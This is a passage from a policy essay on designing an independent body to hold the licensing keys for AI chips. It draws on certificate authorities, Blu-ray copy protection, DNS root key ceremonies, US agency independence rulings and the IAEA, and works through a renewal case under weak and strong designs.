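After 2019 the issuers had good reason to think that voting against shorter certificate lifetimes would achieve nothing, and some stood to gain from them. Sectigo's *CA/Browser Forum passes ballot to reduce SSL/TLS certificates* (2025) says the company endorsed Apple's proposal. Sectigo sells software that renews certificates automatically, which many sites will need if they have to renew every few weeks. Shorter lifetimes make more work for website owners, but they also limit the damage from a stolen key, so the rule isn't bad just because sellers gain from it.

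In a chip consortium, the companies facing frequent renewals would be frontier developers, and they would have votes. The chipmaker would have the browser maker's role, because it would sign the firmware that determines whose licences a chip accepts. Browser makers were able to discipline certificate issuers because they had something to lose from lax checks and earned little from the sites that wanted them. A chipmaker, by contrast, sells to chip owners, so it would have little reason to cut off a licence issuer for being too generous to them.

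Competition between certificate authorities also limited the disruption from disciplining one of them, because an Entrust customer could buy a certificate from another authority the same afternoon. If one consortium issued every chip licence, rejecting its signatures would stop every chip, so nobody would dare to do it. Several competing issuers would solve that problem, but chip owners could then choose the most lenient one.

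### Copy protection on Blu-ray discs

Film studios did not want to sell high-definition discs that people could easily copy, so in 2004 eight companies agreed to develop a protection scheme called the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). Disney and Warner Bros. were film studios. IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Panasonic, Sony and Toshiba made computers, software or electronics, though Sony also owned a studio. Their joint company, AACS LA, licenses the scheme, and a manufacturer that refuses its terms cannot legally sell a player for ordinary Blu-ray films.

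Manufacturers pay annual fees and buy their keys from AACS LA. Film publishers pay too, because factories may not press Blu-ray films without AACS, even for a publisher who does not want copy protection. In the format's early years, independent film-makers reported charges of about $3,000 for a licence, more than $1,000 for each title and four cents a disc. For a first film with a run of 1,000 discs, the fixed charges came to more than $4 a disc, but they would have been negligible for a studio that sold a million copies. The flat fees kept small publishers out to some extent, though the founders may not have intended this.

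Each player contains secret device keys, which it uses to calculate a film's key from a block of data on the disc. If hackers publish a player's keys, AACS LA produces a new block that does not work with those keys, and studios put it on later discs. The player can still play its owner's existing films but not new releases. The block stays small because excluding r players takes at most 2r − 1 encrypted entries, regardless of how many players are in use. Excluding ten players, for example, takes at most 19 entries.

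AACS LA first used this power in April 2007, after hackers had taken keys from PC programs that played discs, including WinDVD. Owners had to install a free update to play new films. Hackers broke the replacement before the first discs that used it reached the shops. AACS LA has since revoked the keys of other computer software, but it is not publicly known to have shut out a popular living-room player. Doing so would have left its members facing thousands of angry customers who had done nothing wrong. A chip consortium would be just as reluctant to stop the chips of a cloud company with thousands of innocent tenants.

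The AACS contract also controls things that have little to do with guarding keys. After 2010, it barred manufacturers from making players that sent high-definition video over analogue cables, and after 2013 it barred them from including any analogue video output. People with older televisions lost a useful feature and had no seat in the consortium.

No court or competition authority is known to have found that AACS LA broke antitrust law. The DVD Copy Control Association, which licenses copy protection for DVDs, has faced more direct complaints. In 2007 it considered requiring the disc to be in the machine during playback. Kaleidescape, a small company whose home servers stored copies of its customers' DVDs, said the rule would put it out of business and violate antitrust law. The association postponed the vote. RealNetworks, which sold a program for copying DVDs, accused the association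 and the studios of an illegal boycott. A federal judge dismissed that claim in January 2010, on the grounds that RealNetworks' losses came from its own unlawful product.

A chip consortium could shut out a start-up with an unusual data centre in the way Kaleidescape feared, by changing a technical rule to one that its own members already met. AACS is strict mainly because its members include studios, which lose sales when a player leaks its keys. A chip consortium would lack this incentive, because most of the harm from weak enforcement would fall on people outside it.

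### The key at the top of the internet's naming system

The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its top level is the root zone, a file that lists who runs .com, .org, .uk and every other ending. Since 2010, digital signatures have let computers check that nobody has altered this file in transit.

Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, and Verisign, the company that runs .com, share the job of signing the DNS root zone, as PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) explains. PTI holds the top key and uses it only to sign other keys. Verisign holds one of those keys and uses it to sign the root zone. ICANN pays for PTI's work, mostly with fees from companies that run domain endings or sell domain names, and Verisign pays more of these fees than any other company.

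PTI keeps copies of the top key in two guarded buildings, in Los Angeles and in Culpeper, Virginia, and normally cannot use the key without outsiders. IANA, the part of ICANN that PTI runs, lists 21 active key holders from 17 countries in *Trusted Community Representatives*. Fourteen are cryptographic officers, seven for each building, and the other seven hold cards for recovering a backup. Another twelve people are in reserve. The representatives are volunteers who can claim travel costs and a stipend. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars active holders from being affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Switching on the device that stores the key requires three of a building's seven officers, and recovering the backup requires five of the seven card holders.

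The officers meet for a signing ceremony about four times a year. A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign sends PTI the list of keys for the next quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN's *The Key to the Internet and Key Ceremonies* (2023) describes the ceremony. Staff take the device and its smart cards out of sealed bags in locked safes, and everyone follows a written script for three to eight hours. Independent auditors watch, and so can anyone with an internet connection. ICANN says each ceremony needs the help of at least a dozen people.

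PTI puts the chance of finding enough dishonest people below one in a million, if 5% of them are dishonest. A simplified version of the calculation starts with the officers. The chance that at least three of seven are dishonest is

P = Σ C(7, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(7−k), for k = 3 to 7, which is about 0.0038.

Four staff members must also cooperate: an administrator, a witness, and one of two people for each of two safes. The chance of finding a dishonest person for all four jobs is 0.05 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²)², or about 0.000024. Multiplying the two results gives roughly one in 11 million.

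This assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others'. If ICANN's management ordered the four staff members to cooperate, only the officers could still refuse, and the chance would rise to about one in 266. A chipmaker that most engineers hoped to work for could similarly influence many people at once. A consortium's quorum would protect it much less if the key holders all came from the chip industry.

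Management can also bypass the officers in an emergency. If the officers cannot travel and time is short, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the officers' deposit boxes while being filmed. PTI needs such a rule because the signatures would otherwise run out. In April 2020, during the pandemic, it held a ceremony with officers watching remotely and signed nine months' worth of keys instead of three. The quorum makes it very difficult to use the key secretly, but it would not stop managers willing to break the rules publicly.

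### The key change of October 2026

ICANN has replaced the top key twice. It postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018 because its measurements raised doubts about whether everyone was ready. According to a timeline on nog.fi, travel restrictions delayed the second change, and PTI abandoned a key it had made in 2023 because the devices that held it were near the end of their service life.

PTI generated the current key in April 2024 and published it in January 2025 so that the servers that look up names could start accepting it. ICANN said that by July 2026 more than 95% of the servers that reported their status accepted it. The switch took place on October 11, 2026. Four days later ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned, though ICANN was still assessing problems reported on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The old key will become invalid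 on January 11, 2027, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists its deletion for April 29.

A chip consortium would also have to replace its key periodically, and a chip that missed the change would stop working when its licences ran out. The internet's experience suggests that a well-prepared key change can go smoothly, but that change took two and a half years from the creation of the new key. If someone stole a licensing key, the consortium would have to move much faster, and chips that store the public key in read-only memory could not switch to a new one at all.

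### Guarding a key and deciding its use

PTI checks requests to change the root zone, and Verisign makes the changes and signs the result. The officers at a ceremony do not decide what the zone contains. The top key may sign only the root's set of keys, so the officers never review the list of domain endings. A ceremony could follow its script perfectly even if ICANN had adopted a bad policy on who may run .org.

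In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings, including .ru. ICANN's chief executive replied that it had no "sanction-levying authority", according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. Ukraine also wanted Russian websites' certificates cancelled, but ICANN said it could not do this because other organisations issue them, according to internetnews.me's *ICANN Refuses Ukrainian Request to Pull Russian Internet Domains* (2022). The key holders had no part in the decision, and ICANN would not have needed their consent to agree to the request.

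Commercial pressure on ICANN has also not involved the key ceremonies. In June 2019 ICANN removed the limit on the price of .org names, despite opposition in nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments. Five months later a new investment firm, Ethos Capital, agreed to pay $1.135 billion for the non-profit registry that runs .org. Fadi Chehadé, a former chief executive of ICANN, was advising the firm. Nobody has proved that ICANN lifted the limit to help a buyer. Charities protested, and California's attorney general, who has legal authority over ICANN, urged it to reject the sale. ICANN's board blocked the sale in April 2020. The safeguards that worked were publicity and the attorney general's oversight.

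A ceremony can enforce a few simple policies that witnesses can check. IANA's rules forbid any signature from the top key that lasts longer than 21 days or, outside emergencies, expires more than 180 days ahead. A consortium could similarly limit each chip owner's reserve of licences, and observers could confirm that nobody had exceeded the limit. But observers could not tell from a signature whether the consortium had believed a member's false account of a training run or invented a reason to delay a rival's application.

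Ceremonies also could not handle the volume of licences, which would be two million a year for a single large developer. The consortium would probably use its top key once a quarter to authorise an everyday key, which software would use to sign the licences. Even if volunteers guarded the top key flawlessly, the consortium's members could still write the software's rules.

The volunteers could also vote on those rules or on disputed licences. They would then be regulators, and companies would start to care who they were. Under its *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, IANA chooses the internet's key holders itself, keeps its discussion of candidates private and may retire an officer after five years. That is acceptable for people who confirm that everyone followed a script. If chipmakers and frontier developers had the same freedom to choose and replace the people who ruled on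 licences, they would also control the decisions.

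## Rules that could keep a key-holding body independent

Companies would find it harder to control a key-holding body if no single office made all its decisions. The law that created the body could divide the body's work, specify what happens when officials miss a deadline, and let outsiders examine its decisions. Each of these safeguards has drawbacks. In the United States, a 2026 Supreme Court ruling has also removed the safeguard Congress traditionally relied on.

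### Separate offices for rules, licences and keys

One office could write the general rules, such as how long a licence may last. A second could apply them to decide whether a particular developer qualifies. A third could guard the licensing key and would sign a licence only if it passed a few mechanical tests: two officers had approved it, it lasted no longer than the rules allowed, and every chip on it was in the official register.

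A rule that applies to every chip gives its author little power over any one company, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out, whereas an operating licence lets its issuer single a company out. Officers who can single companies out should therefore not write the rules as well. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, use a similar separation in a mathematical model of how the people affected by an AI agent could control its computing. Supporters and opponents make contributions, and if the agent has enough net support to run at all, it receives

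computing = min(Γ, ρ(S)),

where S is the net support, ρ is a function that rises with it, and Γ is a safety ceiling based on outside evaluations. No amount of support can lift the agent above Γ. A licensing officer could likewise be generous to a persistent developer only up to a limit that somebody else had set.

Three offices would need more staff and time than one. Like joint control by several governments, they would also protect better against lax licensing than against obstruction, because either the licensing officers or the key guards could stall a rival's application. A company that had shaped the rules might not need to influence anyone else, since even honest officers would be applying rules that suited it.

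### When a licence runs out before anyone decides

US law already favours the applicant when an agency is late in deciding on a renewal. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal in time, the old licence stays in force until the agency decides. One reactor at the Indian Point nuclear plant near New York ran this way for almost five years after its licence's expiry date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is exempt from this part of the act, but a new agency would be covered unless Congress exempted it.

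Chips in Petrie's design would simply stop. An agency bound by the act would therefore have to keep signing temporary licences for a developer it had doubts about, and the developer could prolong the review by sending more documents. Congress could choose a different default, but each one helps somebody:

| If nobody has decided by the expiry date | Who gains | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The chips stop | The applicant's rivals | Officials can shut a company down without giving a reason |
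| The old licence continues | The applicant | The applicant drags out the review |
| The licence continues for a few days, once | The applicant, briefly | Pressure builds on the officer as the extension ends |
| The chips can do only limited work | People who use existing AI services | Engineers may not be able to build it |

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a baseline ruleset that would let chips keep doing some work without a licence. Small clusters could still run anything, and larger ones could run models that the authorities had already approved. A hospital could keep using its model, but the developer could not train a new one. Refusing a licence would then do less damage, so officials would find it easier to refuse and the developer would have less reason to fight. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would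 be very hard to build into the first versions of the technology. Until engineers manage it, a single short licence extension is a reasonable compromise if the official who grants it must give a signed reason.

### A public record of decisions

The body could keep a public log modelled on those that expose false website certificates. The log would have to include applications and refusals as well as licences. Each applicant would receive a dated receipt, and each entry would show which officials handled the application, which rule they applied and how long they took. If chips rejected any licence that was not in the log, officials could not issue one secretly.

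Companies would object to revealing how many chips they run and for what purpose. The log could protect those details by publishing only a hash of the confidential file, which a court could later check against the file. A rival could work out a short fact, such as a chip count, by hashing every number up to ten million in seconds, so the body would have to add a long random number to it before hashing it.

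The timing of entries could still reveal a developer's plans. Competitors or a foreign intelligence service might infer from a burst of applications that a large training run was about to start. The body could publish entries six months late, but a company with 18-day licences would have renewed about ten times by then, so auditors and congressional committees would need to see the entries immediately. BIS could not publish such a log today, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps applications confidential.

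### Recorded conversations and a paid critic

Anyone who argues a case in person to the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, must usually file a public summary within two business days. A key-holding body could adopt the same rule and apply it to its head as well as its staff. Newsroom America reports Representative Foster as saying that Nvidia privately considered chip tracking feasible. If the company had told this to an agency with such a rule, its view would have gone on file.

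The rule might make companies less frank. An engineer who knows of a flaw in a licence check will hesitate to mention it if criminals can read the summary, so the body would have to delay publishing security reports. Companies could also avoid the rule by talking to the president instead. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that White House staff may not privately lobby officials who are deciding certain formal cases, but it is unclear whether that ruling fits the Supreme Court's current view of presidential power.

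Published records do little good unless somebody has time to read them. Most US states pay for an office that represents household customers when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. A key-holding body could similarly reserve board seats for public-interest groups and pay for specialists who could read confidential files and appeal against a renewal. Fifteen specialists at $400,000 each would cost $6 million a year, or $1.20 per chip if five million chips shared the cost. The public would then have someone arguing for shorter licences without having to overcome the difficulty of organising that Stigler described. However, a president could choose friendly groups, and some groups may depend on money from AI companies or from donors with strong views about AI.

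Chandra and colleagues would let affected people take part directly, with a formula that gives many small contributions more weight than one large one. Each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. Five supporters who give 4 units each score (5 × 2)² = 100, and a single opponent who gives 36 units scores 36. If the opponent instead splits those 36 units among nine employees, who contribute 4 each, that side scores (9 × 2)² = 324. Chandra and colleagues assume that some other system prevents such collusion. They also exclude agents that could do catastrophic or irreversible harm, so the method is a poor fit for licensing frontier developers.

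### Keys held by several governments

If several governments held keys, no single president or minister would control the chips. Aarne and Petrie would require signatures from all or most of the governments to change the rules, but a licence from any one of a group of major states could be enough. A company would then lose the use of its chips only if every government in the group refused. This would protect companies from a hostile government, but a dangerous developer would need approval from only one of those governments.

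In *d/acc* (2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin suggests requiring industrial AI hardware to get weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. Each signature would cover every chip at once, so the signatories could not favour one company or shut down its rival. They also could not stop one reckless developer without stopping everyone else, so the scheme would be useful only in a global emergency.

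Joint control would be slow, and if every government had a veto, the one least worried about AI would decide how strict the rules could be. Aarne and Petrie also mention that large multinationals might have enough bargaining power to get votes, which would put licence holders among the signatories.

Control by one country also has drawbacks. Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over claims that it could track its chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such back doors. Foreign buyers would have a much stronger reason to worry if the US government alone held the licensing keys.

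### What the Supreme Court left of agency independence

For most of the past century, Congress protected regulators from presidents by making the regulators hard to dismiss. The usual law, like the one for the NRC, let a president remove a commissioner only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this protection in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law.

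In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be free to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

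This ruling would almost certainly cover a US key-holding body. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports the Court's view that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties, as a key-holding body would if it refused a developer a licence. On the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception and let one of its governors, Lisa Cook, stay in office while her case continues. The vote was five to four, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The exception depends on the special history of central banking, which a chip regulator could not claim.

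Congress still decides what an agency may do and by what procedure. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members, or a supermajority for important decisions. If a five-member commission needed four votes to act, the president's party would normally need at least one vote from the other party. But the president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

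Whether a commission can still act after losing members depends on how Congress words its quorum rule. A five-member commission with two members left cannot act if the rule requires three, but even a single remaining member can act if the rule requires only a majority of those serving, according to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives markets, has had only one member for more than a year.

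A fixed quorum could make a key-holding body vulnerable to dismissals. If chips stopped working when their licences expired, a president could shut down the whole industry by dismissing three of five commissioners, leaving too few to renew licences. If old licences stayed valid instead, the same dismissals would free every developer from review. Congress could avoid both outcomes by letting career staff renew undisputed licences while the commission lacked a quorum.

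Presidents have other ways to control an agency. The National Law Review points out that a 2025 executive order requires independent agencies to send major rules to the White House for review, and that the president can now dismiss an official who refuses. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who voted with the majority, wrote that Congress's broad grants of power to agencies remain, but "now the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand" (quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means*).

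Losing legal protection may weaken agencies' independence less than it seems. In *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook*, published in the Yale Journal on Regulation, law professor Zachary Price cites a 2023 study that found little connection between agencies' legal protection and their reputation for independence. Price thinks job security matters more for career staff, who depend on their salaries, than for commissioners, who easily find other work. The Court did not decide whether career staff can keep that security, but Price argues they should, as long as someone above them can overrule their decisions.

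Congress could therefore give licensing decisions to career officers and let the head of the body overrule them only in a signed, published order. The president could still overrule the officers through the head, but it would be much harder to do so quietly. In the Megaspeed inquiry, by contrast, the restrictions on BIS staff became public only because people talked to reporters.

### A treaty body for comparison

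No single government can dismiss the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not secretly using nuclear material for weapons. A board of 35 governments appoints the director general for four years, with the approval of the wider membership. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei contradicted the US government by reporting no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States, which pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget, opposed a third term for him, but other countries did not support the effort, and the board reappointed him in 2005. By contrast, a US president could immediately remove the chair of a US chip commission over a similar disagreement.

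The IAEA has less power than a key-holding body would. It can report a country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot switch off a reactor. Governments can also reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. Countries might not have accepted such an independent agency if it had been able to switch off their reactors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency took eleven years to create. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, count seven years from the first US proposal for international control of atomic energy in 1946 to the speech that began serious talks, three more to negotiate the statute, and another before it came into force. They think AI is developing too quickly for governments to take that long again.

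### One renewal under two designs

Suppose a frontier developer has 100,000 chips on 18-day licences. Shortly before they are renewed, an inspection finds 400 chips missing from a data centre that should hold 5,000. The developer says a contractor took them away for repair. Stopping all its chips would cost it about $4.8 million a day.

Under a weak design, one agency inside the Commerce Department writes the rules, issues the licences and holds the key. Its files are secret, and old licences continue until it decides. Influence could enter at six points:

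1. The developer's lawyers helped to draft the rule on missing chips, which gives owners a "reasonable period" to find them and does not define it.
2. An auditor whom the developer chose and pays records the 400 chips as being in transit.
3. The day before the licences expire, the developer sends 30,000 pages of shipping records. Nobody can read them in time, so the licences continue.
4. The officer on the case hopes to work for the developer one day and does not ask the contractor for proof.
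5. The developer's top lawyer telephones the head of the agency, who tells the officer to send all further questions through the head's office.
6. The developer's chief executive complains to the president. The commerce secretary has the agency renew all 100,000 licences, and no document explains why.

The developer may need only one or two of these to work. Under a strong design it faces more obstacles, although each stage still leaves some room for influence:

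1. A separate office wrote the rule after a public hearing, and chips missing for more than five days get no licence. The developer may still have persuaded that office to choose five days instead of two.
2. A randomly assigned auditor, paid from a central fund, counts the chips, and a second team may repeat the count without warning. A bribe is still possible, but riskier.
3. The developer must apply ten days before the licences expire, and late documents do not extend the deadline. It can still send too many documents on time.
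4. Two career officers review the file separately. They refuse licences for the 400 missing chips, hold back the other 4,600 at the site until a recount, and renew the remaining 95,000. Both officers may still share the industry's outlook or want a job in it.
5. The lawyer's call goes into the public record, and the public-interest specialists can appeal if the officers give way. The developer may have friends among the groups that chose those specialists.
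6. The head of the body can overrule the officers only in a published order. The president can still dismiss a head who refuses to sign one.
7. The key guards and an allied government both have to sign. Either could stall as a favour to a rival, so the chips can have one extension of five days.

Holding back 5,000 chips costs the developer at most 5,000 × 24 × $2 = $240,000 a day, a twentieth of the cost of a complete stop. The lower cost gives the developer less reason to fight and officials less reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

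The strong design is affordable. If 50 large owners each renewed 20 times a year, and each renewal took two officers 40 hours each, the work would take 80,000 hours a year and require about 50 officers. At $400,000 each, they would cost $20 million a year. Honest companies would also face paperwork and occasional delays. The developer's best remaining ways to influence the body would be through the writing of the rules and the president's power over the head of the body. A more careful review of individual licences would not affect either.

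### The case against creating the body

Some critics oppose building the system at all. Vipra's *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls* argues that governments tend to extend a technology beyond its original purpose, as when police acquire facial recognition to find missing children and end up using it for mass surveillance. A state that favoured certain companies could monitor and shut down the ordinary business of others. The technology would make such an extension easy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that renewing a licence could require a chip to report its activity or location, so a body created to catch smugglers could later demand much more.

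Vipra also expects the controls to entrench large American AI companies and to push China and other countries into making their own chips. The controls might then fail abroad while companies and citizens at home remained under closer surveillance.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a central regulator on practical and political grounds. Ball proposes that governments instead authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers that chose to join would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A developer that lost its certificate would lose this protection but could keep its chips running, so it would have less reason to corrupt the certifier than to corrupt a key-holding body. But developers could choose their certifier, as factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors.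 Ball proposes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to work better than Gujarat's original rules did.

Aarne and Petrie, who support hardware controls, expect governments to adopt a system this strong only if they come to see AI as about as dangerous as nuclear technology, in which case they would impose some control anyway. Shared keys and limited reporting could then be less intrusive than the alternatives. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of surveillance, but it does not show that a government would choose those safeguards. Aarne and Petrie also describe chips that can prove what they have been doing but have no off-switch. Companies would still want to influence whoever judged the proofs, but no official could stop a chip by refusing to sign.

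Vipra's point about large companies is harder to answer. If a frontier developer captured the body and used it to keep out competitors, the public could be worse off than with no licensing. Carpenter and Moss call that outcome strong capture. A law could reduce this danger by exempting small owners and making refusals easy to appeal, but the exemption would also give smugglers a reason to split their chips among many small companies.

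Critics of a public body also have to say who should hold the keys instead. If chips contain a licence check and no public body controls it, the chipmaker probably will. O'Gara and colleagues envisage licensing under company policy as well as national law. A chipmaker could then cut off a customer for commercial reasons, without a public log or a right of appeal. Vipra opposes company control too and would leave the mechanism out of the chips altogether. That position is consistent, but it would need a law to stop chipmakers from adding a licence check for their own purposes. A draft of the Chip Security Act went some way towards this by prohibiting features that disable a chip without due process, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.
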